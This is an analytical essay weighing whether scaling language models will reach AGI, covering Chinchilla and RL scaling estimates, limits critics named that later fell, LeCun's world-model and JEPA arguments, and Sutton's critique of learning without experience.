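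The constants in the Chinchilla scaling formula are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce the fit and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the published figures biases predictions. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the Chinchilla team probably ran fewer than 500. The formula also put the best model size for Chinchilla's computing budget at 40 billion parameters, although other methods in the original paper had led the team to build a 70-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula on a different collection of text and got 70 billion.

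Extrapolation is a bigger problem for forecasting AGI from the curve. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on larger training runs than the ones used to fit it, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in computation widened. OpenAI has done better with its own methods, and reported predicting some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

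In a lecture covered by R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus objected that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", rather than true laws, and he thinks the scaling trend has already begun to fade. (Moore's law is the trend of chips holding ever more transistors.) He is right that nothing guarantees the scaling trend will continue. But Moore's law is an odd comparison for a sceptic, because it lasted for decades while people kept predicting its end.

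### More practice and more thinking

The 2022 formula covers only pretraining, and there are now other ways to turn computation into ability. OpenAI increased its pretraining computation about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). OpenAI made another tenfold increase for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model.

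From late 2024, companies put much more effort into RL on tasks with checkable answers. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more computation per question. RL trains models to make good use of these long chains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared one of Anthropic's models with the reasoning model that was probably built from it. RL helped somewhat even with the length of the reasoning held constant, but most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer.

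Pretraining still matters. Brockman told Kantrowitz that a better pretrained model learns faster in RL because it starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

### The limits that fell

The argument that persuades most people is probably an informal one, based on track record. Critics name something that language models can't do, and then a later model does it, while still being a transformer first trained to predict the next token. After this has happened enough times, people stop believing claims that language models will never be able to do something.

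Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, presents a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer asks why, if language models had a hard ceiling, they didn't hit it before they developed common sense and some ability to reason. The Believer thinks it would be strange for the ceiling to sit exactly between mediocre and good reasoning. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

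The objections from Patel's Skeptic date from December 2023, when he wrote the essay. The table lists them with a few limits that other people named.

| Limit | Who named it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT lacks common sense | The psychologist Steven Pinker | Fell within a month, with GPT-4, in Patel's judgment |
| RL brings out abilities a model already has but adds none | Patel's Skeptic | Fell |
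| Models can't repair real software (GPT-4 managed 1.7% of one test) | Patel's Skeptic | Fell |
| Writing a scientific paper would take a model trained with 10^35 operations | Patel's Skeptic | Fell |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Many people, as a warning sign | Fell |
| Models can't absorb a new idea from one telling, as a child can | Patel's Skeptic | Stands for the weights, though a model can use the idea while it is in context |
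| Models can't learn to drive in 20 hours | LeCun | Stands |

The objection about RL mattered most, because the Skeptic thought language models had no other way to overcome the shortage of text. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that RL has since let models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of thinking.

The Skeptic's estimate of 10^35 operations was far too high. If 100,000 GPUs each did 10^15 operations a second for four months, the total would be about 10^27, a hundred million times less. But the Skeptic extrapolated from pretraining curves, and models probably beat the estimate because RL and longer reasoning did what pretraining alone would have needed far more computation to do. This supports the view that language models are a base worth building on more than the view that making them bigger would have been enough.

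*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Its proof therefore makes it hard to argue that AI solves only those famous problems that happen to suit it. The proof also came much sooner than forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected. A week earlier they had predicted one around 2035, and in July they had predicted one in the 2040s, although some of them had probably not updated their forecasts for a while. But naming the problem as a warning sign is different from saying that a language model could never solve it, so the proof does not contradict critics who made no forecast about it.

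Whether the foundation stayed the same through all this depends, again, on whether later training and the harness count as part of the architecture.

Nobody has kept a full list of predictions about what language models could not do, and the ones that failed are more likely to be repeated. Still, most of the predicted limits that models have overcome concern what a model can do after expensive training, while the two that remain concern learning something lasting from very little experience. Past successes are therefore a good reason to expect models to overcome the next limit in mathematics or programming, but a much weaker reason to expect them to start learning the way a teenager learns to drive.

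### Lower error and general ability

Patel's Skeptic points out that models already beat people at predicting the next token. If that skill were general intelligence, AGI would have arrived years ago. The prediction loss is also an average over every token, so a small drop could come from better reasoning or just from better guesses about names and phrasing.

The Believer answers that predicting text well requires understanding it. To predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*, a model has to understand the gene-centred view of evolution, and to continue a new short story, it has to understand the characters' psychology. Training on computer code also makes a model better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that it has learned some structure that code and language share.

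The Skeptic replies that the training algorithm did the learning, and the model is only the result. Einstein, the Skeptic argues, was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and giving him the finished theory would not have made him more intelligent. If AGI means learning new things quickly, as Goldfeder and colleagues propose, then the Skeptic has found a real gap that a lower loss does not close. Success on unfamiliar puzzles, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, would be better evidence of that ability.

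RL has given the objection a new form. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, such as mathematics, but that grading a poem is much harder. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that because companies run RL on the abilities they can check and care about, benchmark scores are now a weaker guide to other abilities than they were when pretraining drove progress.

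### Running out of text

The 2022 formula also predicts what happens if the text runs out. Suppose Chinchilla's developers had been limited to 1.4 trillion tokens. However large they made the model, the term B/D^β would have stayed at 0.163, so the loss could never have fallen below 1.853. With four times as much text, a model only four times the size of Chinchilla would have reached the same loss.

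In 2023 Patel's Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out within a year, and estimated that a model that could write scientific papers would need 100,000 times as much data as was available. The Skeptic thought reusing text and training on images would help a little, but nowhere near enough. Amodei had told Patel that there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, and guessed that "this will not be a blocker".

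So far Amodei's guess looks better. K2-Horizon's builders relied heavily on synthetic text, and RL lets a model produce its own practice material. Hassabis told Big Technology that developers can "wring more juice" out of the data they already have. But good text is still in short supply, and Ord expects pretraining's share of companies' computation to shrink as it runs out. Companies would then rely more on RL, which is expensive.

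### The price of more reinforcement learning

Ord's estimate starts from two graphs of scores on the AIME competition, which OpenAI published in 2024 with its first reasoning model, o1. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more computation for thinking, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times more for RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times more computation. The training curve for o3, the next model, roughly fits this, rising from 26% to 88% as computation for RL grew 10,000-fold.

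Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one step takes about 1,000 times more thinking. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL. Ord thinks this is because RL gives a model very little to learn from. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right.

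Scaling up RL was still good value at first because companies had spent so little on it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, ten times more RL makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had reached that point with Grok 4. Ord estimates that to get one more GPT-sized step from RL, xAI would have to replace each GPU in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then run them on five years of the world's electricity.

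Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds Ord's evidence thin. He read his slopes off a handful of points, and OpenAI had left the numbers off the graph's horizontal axis. A later version of the graph gives relative numbers, which answers part of this complaint. Epoch AI's better argument is that the slope can change. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it used little compute. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 1,000,000 to about 1,000, which would still take a lot of compute but would no longer be an absurd amount.

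The gains from scaling reinforcement learning (RL) probably have a ceiling as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute, and modeled it with S-shaped curves, which rise quickly in the middle and then level off. On such a curve, more compute eventually adds little, and further improvement requires a better method.

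Epoch AI also answers Ord's worry that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, a model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. That December, a newer model used 5 million to reach the same score. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year overall. This makes existing abilities cheaper, but it doesn't show that companies can keep paying for new ones.

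### Are returns shrinking?

In one sense, the returns from scaling language models have always been diminishing. Under the 2022 Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 100 times more computation, and halving it again takes about 100 times more still. Steady progress therefore requires spending to keep multiplying. OpenAI's computing power had been roughly tripling every year, according to figures the company published.

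Gains in ability did not visibly slow in 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved years before forecasters expected. The cost of those gains is much harder to determine, because Brockman would not discuss Astra's size or design with Stratechery, and other companies are no more open. Progress can stay rapid while returns on spending worsen, as long as spending grows fast enough to compensate.

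Ord thinks this may be happening, and that the growth in spending may be "masking fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms". Such a flaw would be a reason to look for a different way of learning, and it would count against Brockman's view more than Hassabis's. But Ord's forecast is milder than his calculation suggests. He is neutral on whether the pretraining curves will keep holding, accepts that companies may find a new use for computation when the present ones run out, and expects scaling to become about half as important as before. In February 2026 he predicted only a little slowing that year and an appreciable slowdown from 2027 on. The successes of 2026 therefore don't refute him, but another year or two of similar progress would.

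## The view that intelligence needs a model of the physical world

Yann LeCun objects that language models learn to predict text, whereas he believes an intelligent system has to learn to predict the world, including the effects of its own actions. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he says that this world could be simulated rather than physical, but that any such environment is much richer than what language can express.

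### Useful, and good at code and mathematics

LeCun concedes that language models are useful, most of all for coding and mathematics. He thinks they work so well there because reasoning in those fields consists largely of manipulating symbols, according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's startup, AMI Labs. In February 2026 he added law to these fields, according to the Hindustan Times article *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

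He used to concede less. In the slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024) listed writing assistance and first drafts among the things language models are good for, and said that they "do not really reason" and do not really plan. Two years later, nine months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he counted mathematics among their strengths. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the view he held by then, though it fits poorly with his 2024 view. In terms of the earlier example with Bayes' rule, he had raised q, the chance of such successes if language models are not enough, before the most famous success occurred, which is much better than raising it afterwards.

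The concession about symbolic work is large because it covers programming, law and much of theoretical science, and OpenAI's definition of AGI gives a lot of weight to such work. Gamble answers that most of the economy runs on physical systems such as factories and power grids, where text only describes the work. Someone could accept both points and conclude that LeCun's view holds for physical abilities like a cat's but not for symbolic work like a lawyer's.

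### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun often argues from a calculation about data. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, reports a version from late November 2026. LeCun puts nearly all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, with about three bytes to a token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. So the text comes to

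30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes,

and the child's visual input comes to

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The arithmetic is right, and both totals are close to 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The inputs are rough and have changed. Two megabytes a second assumes one byte a second for each nerve fibre and about a million fibres per eye. In the 2024 interview with Fridman, LeCun used 20 megabytes a second and a smaller amount of text, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. The Decoder's report on a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown of Google DeepMind combines the older rate of 20 megabytes a second with the newer total of 10¹⁴ bytes, but that rate over 16,000 hours gives about 10¹⁵ bytes.

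When the ratio was 50 to 1, LeCun could argue that text contains too little data. At the revised ratio of 1 to 1, the child has received no more raw data than the model, so any difference in what they have learned must come from the kind of data, the way they learn, or what the child was born with. The count starts at birth, so it leaves out whatever evolution supplied. For example, Transformer mentions that newborns minutes old already prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face.

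Bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. Fridman objected that language is highly compressed. The sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" takes about 40 bytes and sums up many observations, while a second of looking at a blank wall takes two million bytes and teaches almost nothing. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and think. Someone who imagines a water bottle turned on its side, he said, is not using words. His reply is a good reason to think text leaves something out, but it doesn't establish how much.

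LeCun's own design makes the byte count look even less relevant, because it is meant to discard most of the bytes. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a small model that reduces each image to 192 numbers. At four bytes a number and ten images a second, that would be about 8 kilobytes a second, less than half a percent of what he says the optic nerves carry. The model's scenes are very simple, and a real kitchen would need far more numbers. Still, if most of what reaches the eye is noise, the total number of bytes can't measure how much a child has learned.

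People born blind are a harder case for the calculation, because they never receive the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun could correctly answer that touch and hearing also teach a child about the physical world, but then his argument doesn't need the figure for the optic nerve.

Sensory data isn't scarce either. LeCun told the audience in India that people upload about 10¹⁴ bytes of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. If the amount of data were the main obstacle, companies could remove it by training on video. LeCun spent about ten years training systems to predict the missing parts of videos and images, and he calls the result a complete failure. His case therefore depends on his claim about how a system should learn from video, and the data calculation shows little more than that text is not the only large source of data.

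The calculation also complicates LeCun's comparison with the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. NDTV reported one user's reply that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. LeCun would probably agree, since he thinks children spend those years building the model of the world that makes driving easy to learn, but that would make the 20 hours only the last part of the training.

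### Errors that pile up

LeCun's second argument is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those already written, a procedure known as autoregression. In slides from January 2024, LeCun (2024) pictures all possible answers as a branching tree, in which the correct answers occupy a small part. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the model outside that part. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

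P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

This shrinks exponentially as n grows, and the slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still calling such models doomed in September 2025, a year after reasoning models arrived.

Suppose e is 1%. The middle column of the table follows LeCun's formula. The last column is for a model that catches and repairs 99% of its errors straight away, which reduces the effective error rate to 0.01%.

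| Steps | No correction | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 36.8% |

The formula holds only if the risk of error is the same at every step and every error is final. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption when he spoke to Fridman. Suppose instead that nine questions in ten are easy and the model makes no errors on them, while on the tenth it errs at 10% of the steps. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of the 100-step answers are now correct instead of 37%. About 90% of the 1,000-step answers are correct too.

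The assumption that errors are final is even weaker. It can hold in practice. For example, a model commenting on a chess game may write that a queen has been captured when it has not, and then treat the capture as a fact from then on. But a model can also acknowledge a mistake and correct it. Under the definition on LeCun's slide, a token leaves the correct part of the tree only if nothing written afterwards could correct the answer. Almost anything can be followed by a retraction, so on that definition e must be tiny. If e counts ordinary mistakes, it may well be 1%, but those mistakes are not final. The argument works only if final errors are common, and LeCun gives no reason to think they are.

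LeCun answers part of this in posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, where he accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't remove the problem entirely. The last row of the table supports him. With 99% of errors repaired, a 10,000-step answer does as badly as a 100-step answer without repairs, so the limit is a hundred times longer but still exists.

The exponential decline in the chance of being on track disappears if the model can go back and correct an old mistake at any later point. Let e be the chance of going off track at each step, and r the chance of getting back on track at each step after that. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the probability of being on track settles at r/(e + r). With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is about 91%, however long the answer. Fridman had asked LeCun whether a model might drift back towards the truth in this way.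 A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made a related point, that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

Results since 2024 support Fridman. If each token in a reasoning model's chain had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error that the model could not correct, a 1,000-token chain would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, but o3 scored 88% on the AIME competition. Either the risk per token is far below 1% or the models recover from many of their mistakes, and probably both are true.

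A narrower worry remains about work where nothing reveals a mistake. A coding agent can run the code and read the error message, and a second agent can check a proof, but business advice and medical plans often have no such check. This worry fits LeCun's concession about code and mathematics much better than the formula does, because the formula implies that long proofs would fail too.

### Predicting what an action will do

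LeCun's third argument is the most important one for his own research. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an action the system imagines taking, and predicts the resulting state. A system with such a model can compare the predicted results of different actions and choose the best action. LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. At Brown he said only that almost none of today's agents can do it, which is easier to defend.

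In an example from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's report of a 2026 interview, someone says the car wash is 100 metres away and asks whether to walk. Many language models recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to be there. LeCun says that a model can write about what might happen without simulating it, and that its chain of reasoning compares how good the plans sound when it should compare what they would lead to. A single question like this proves little, since a company can easily train its next model on it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun acknowledges that companies keep training models on the common questions, but says there will always be a long tail they haven't covered.

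Whether a model has learned something about the world or only how people talk about it depends partly on its internal workings. Researchers have studied this question using small networks trained on a single kind of sequence, for which they know exactly what the correct internal model would be.

In 2022, according to Transformer, one group trained an early GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was given only the names of the squares in the order of play, not the board or the rules. Othello is a good test because the legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which the list of moves doesn't state. Each move turns over every line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. The researchers found that the network's internal activity represented the board and that it used this representation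 to play.

The result refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict the next token can only learn surface patterns. The network also partly meets LeCun's definition, because a move in Othello is an action and the network has to work out the new position after each one. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the list of moves fully determines the position. A kitchen has far more detail to track, and text doesn't fully determine its state because nobody writes down every movement in it.

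In a later study, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City until the networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But the map of the city implied by the networks' behaviour was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections. Ordinary journeys use little of the map, so a network can do well on common routes by learning which turns usually follow which. A false street causes no errors until a journey depends on it, such as when a road closure forces a detour.

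The taxi study therefore supports LeCun's view that excellent performance doesn't guarantee a sound underlying model. But training on sequences doesn't always produce a bad map, since the Othello network learned a good one. The difference is probably that a mistake about an Othello board soon leads to an illegal move, while a mistake about a New York street may not matter for thousands of journeys. If so, a language model should model more accurately the things its training tests often and thoroughly. The clearest examples are code and mathematics, where models are trained with RL on checkable answers.

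Neither study used a general language model, so they show only what can happen. The evidence for large models is mixed. *From language models to world models*, an article by CNIL, the French data protection authority, says these models have grasped some aspects of the world in a way that fits the laws of physics, but still sometimes reason about it inconsistently. It also notes that researchers disagree on whether "world model" means understanding how the world works or predicting its future. LeCun uses the second meaning, while people who cite the Othello result often mean something closer to the first.

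Systems that generate video have a similar weakness. Google's Genie 3 turns a text description into a realistic scene that an AI agent can move around in for a few minutes. World Labs, a startup that also builds such systems, says these systems show what a viewer would see rather than what is there, so a city may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. LeCun would attribute this to training systems to get the pixels right.

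LeCun also objects that language models do not search. A planner compares the outcomes of many possible actions, but a language model, he says, just produces an answer. In the conversation with Manyika, he accepts that systems that generate many answers and use a second network to pick the best one are doing a primitive kind of search, but he calls them "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, much of what impressed people in 2026 did not come from pure LLMs, so his argument would not apply to it. But LeCun does not limit his claim to pure LLMs. In December 2025, according to The Information Bottleneck's *Yann LeCun* (2025), he listed synthetic data, human trainers and new versions of RL as ways to improve LLMs and said of the whole plan, "It's just never going to work". He can't exclude the improved systems from his criticism and also predict that the improvements will fail.

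### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative starts from the reason his work on video failed. He gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when let go, but nobody can predict in which direction. A network trained to minimize the squared error of each pixel in the next image does best by predicting a blurred average of all the possible directions. A language model avoids this problem by giving a separate probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are far too many possible video frames to give each one a probability.

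JEPA avoids the problem by predicting only a summary of the next image. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of each molecule.

LeWorldModel is a good example to follow through, because it is small and has few parts. It learns from recordings of images and of the actions taken between them, with no labels and no rewards. An encoder turns the image at time t into a summary zₜ. A predictor takes this summary and the action aₜ, and produces a guess ẑₜ₊₁ at the next summary. The encoder then summarises the image that actually came next, and training reduces the squared distance between the two:

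‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

The loss compares summaries rather than pixels, which creates a problem known as collapse. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor, so if the encoder gives every image the same summary, the predictor can always be right, and the loss falls to zero even though the system has learned nothing.

Much of the research on JEPA has been about preventing this. Meta's versions for images and video produce the target summary with a second encoder, which slowly follows the first and can't be adjusted directly by the training signal. This works, but Maes and colleagues say the theory behind it is still limited. Their own model adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the summaries to spread out in a bell curve in every direction. Checking this directly in 192 dimensions would be hard, so the program projects the summaries onto 1,024 random lines and measures how far the values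 on each line are from a bell curve. If all the summaries were the same, they would form a single spike on every line, and the penalty would be large. The full loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times the penalty.

To act, the system needs an image of the goal. The encoder summarises both the present scene and the goal. The program then draws many random sequences of actions, and the predictor works through each one step by step, using each predicted summary to predict the next. The program scores a sequence by the distance between its final summary and the summary of the goal, keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them and repeats. LeCun says language models lack this kind of search. The system carries out the first few actions, then looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

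The JEPA system replans because, according to Maes and colleagues, prediction errors accumulate over longer plans. LeCun, their colleague, says the same problem dooms language models. Replanning lets the system keep checking its predictions against the world, much as a coding agent does when it runs a test. Compounding error is therefore no reason to prefer JEPA to a language model, unless errors accumulate more slowly in predictions about summaries.

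LeWorldModel uses transformers, as Meta's versions do. LeCun would also keep language models, as one part of a three-part system, according to 鉅亨網. The language model would handle conversation, and would do code, mathematics and paperwork by itself. A world model would predict the consequences of actions, and a third part would hold the goals and safety constraints. He says the system could not break its constraints, because it would reject any plan it predicted would break them. This guarantee depends on accurate predictions, and he accepts that the world model or the goals could be wrong, though he thinks such faults would be easier to find than a language model's.

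### What the JEPA experiments have shown

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from video first, and its developers then trained an action predictor on top of the finished encoder. Transformer reports that a robot running it could move specified objects on command without having seen them before. This is evidence for LeCun's view, since he says a world model should provide this kind of generalisation. But the system is still far from an agent that can clear a dinner table, and Transformer notes that planning by imagined trial and error is so far limited to fairly short and specific tasks.

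LeWorldModel came out in March 2026. It has about 15 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than the largest K2-Horizon model, and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks against two other JEPA systems, PLDM and DINO-WM. PLDM also learns everything from pixels but needs a loss with seven terms. DINO-WM relies on a large image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images.

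| Task | What the system controls | Result for LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | An agent that pushes a block into a target position in 2D | Beat both |
| Reacher | An arm with two joints in 2D | Beat both |
| OGBench-Cube | A robot arm that moves a cube in 3D | Slightly behind DINO-WM |
| Two-Room | An agent that moves between two rooms in 2D | Behind both |

On Push-T its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's, and 鉅亨網 reports the model's rate as 96%. It also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, in under a second. Yet it did worst on the simplest task, which is set in two nearly empty rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the rooms contain too little variety to fill a bell curve in 192 dimensions, so the term that prevents collapse may distort the summaries of very simple worlds.

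They also checked what the summaries contain. A linear formula could recover the block's position in Push-T from the 192 numbers with a correlation of 0.986, and its angle with a correlation of 0.902. They then made objects jump to random places in the middle of a recording. The model's prediction error, which they treat as surprise, rose sharply in all three environments, while a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. They take this as a sign of physical understanding, but a system whose summaries record position and mostly ignore colour would react the same way whether or not it had learned that objects can't teleport.

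These results show that a JEPA can learn a small world with little compute and plan in it, which years of trouble with collapse had put in some doubt. They provide very little evidence about whether JEPA is a route to AGI. The tasks are simulated, the plans are short, and the training recordings have to cover the environment well and include the actions. Maes and colleagues list all of these as limitations except the simulation. None of the systems they compared was a language model, so the experiments don't test LeCun's claim that JEPA can learn something that language models can't.

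The case for JEPA is therefore similar to the case for neural networks in 1970 or 1988. It rests on an argument and some encouraging small results, which nobody has shown to hold at a larger scale. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly "GPT-2 equivalents". Unlike GPT-2, many promising small systems never led to anything much better.

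### LeCun's dated predictions

At Davos early in 2025, LeCun predicted that a new kind of AI architecture would emerge within three to five years and far exceed existing systems, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). He added that nobody in their right mind would then use today's kind of generative AI as the central component of a system. This is a good prediction because anyone will be able to check in 2030 whether the leading systems still have a language model at their centre.

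At Brown in April 2026, LeCun was more cautious about human-level AI. He said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards it, without having reached it. In June he told a conference in Paris that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", as reported in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). This directly contradicts Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027. By the end of 2027 it should be clear that at least one of them was wrong, though that depends on how "genius" is defined. At the same event LeCun stopped short of calling language models a dead end, saying that building better ones could be one path forward but was "kind of a slow way".

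LeCun also does not expect general and reliable agents until they are based on world models, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*. This forecast is harder to test, because if an agent built on a language model did become general and reliable, a defender of LeCun could say that it must have learned a world model internally, as the Othello network did. The forecast can be tested only if "based on" means that the builders deliberately trained the world model by some method other than predicting tokens.

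The prediction with the nearest deadline dates from May 2026. Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) reports that LeCun expects the industry to recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027. According to 鉅亨網, he said the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone by then, though this doesn't mean anyone will have a solution. Because this is a forecast about opinion, whether it comes true won't show whether language models are sufficient.

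With only weeks left, his prediction that the need will be obvious to everyone by early 2027 looks likely to fail as he worded it. Altman and Hassabis allow for big new ideas but don't treat the present method as a dead end, and Brockman considers the question closed. All three would have to change their minds over the winter for the prediction to come true.

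## The view that intelligence must learn from its own experience

While LeCun mainly objects to what language models learn to predict, Richard Sutton objects to how they learn. He thinks an intelligent system must keep acting, seeing what happens and adjusting for as long as it runs.

### From imitation to no learning on the job

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models do not meet this definition.

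He starts by arguing that a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it learns what a person would say in a given situation. Those people had a model of the world, but in his view the network only mimics what they said. For example, a network trained on thousands of repair manuals can write what a mechanic would write about a noisy engine, but it never tested that advice on an engine during pretraining.

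Sutton also says that a language model has no goal about the world. When Patel suggested that its goal was to predict the next token, Sutton answered that the tokens arrive whatever the system predicts, so a good prediction changes nothing outside the system.

Sutton argued that without a goal, a language model in normal use gets no feedback on what it should have said, whereas a chess program gets the result of its game. Patel pointed out that a model can predict the user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model still won't be surprised, meaning that it won't change if the reply differs from its prediction.

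Sutton concludes that a language model can't learn on the job. He thinks this matters because the world is far too large for anyone to teach a system all of it beforehand, an idea he calls the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, has to learn what a particular client likes and how a particular company works.

Sutton's first two points are accurate about pretraining, but RL gives a model a goal and a way to fail. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He said mathematics is a special case because it is mostly computation, whereas a system must learn about the physical world by observing consequences. A commenter on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* questioned Sutton's use of McCarthy's definition, because an intelligent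 servant can pursue someone else's goals.

Sutton's point about feedback applies more to how companies deploy language models than to the networks themselves. If a programmer runs code that a model wrote and the tests fail, the company could record the failure and train the model on it. Sutton is right that released models seldom learn from their own experience, but he hasn't shown that a language model couldn't.

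### Patel's replies

Patel's best reply is that imitation gives trial and error a starting point. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he argues that nobody could have used RL to train a model from scratch to win Olympiad gold or write a whole application.

Some arithmetic supports his view. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and it carries that much only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model passes one time in a hundred, an attempt carries about 0.08 bits on average. A network that starts by writing random tokens will practically never prove a theorem, so almost every attempt earns zero reward and the network has nothing to learn from. Pretraining on human text raises the chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

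Sutton objected that prior knowledge must be a first guess about some truth, and that language models have no truth to guess at. The objection is correct for pretraining alone. Once reinforcement learning supplies a test that an answer can pass or fail, the pretrained network provides a first guess about how to pass it, so Patel's reply meets the objection.

Patel also describes imitation as a form of RL in which each attempt is one token long. The mathematics is indeed close. Suppose a model samples a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the actual next token x, and 0 otherwise. On average, RL then changes the weights in proportion to

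p(x) ∇log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability the model gave to x, and ∇log p(x) is the direction of change that raises log p(x) fastest. Pretraining uses ∇log p(x) alone, so the two updates differ only in size. But Sutton's complaint was that the model's predictions have no consequences, and here they still have none, because the text continues as its author wrote it whatever the model guesses. Patel's reply shows a likeness between two training methods and leaves the complaint unanswered.

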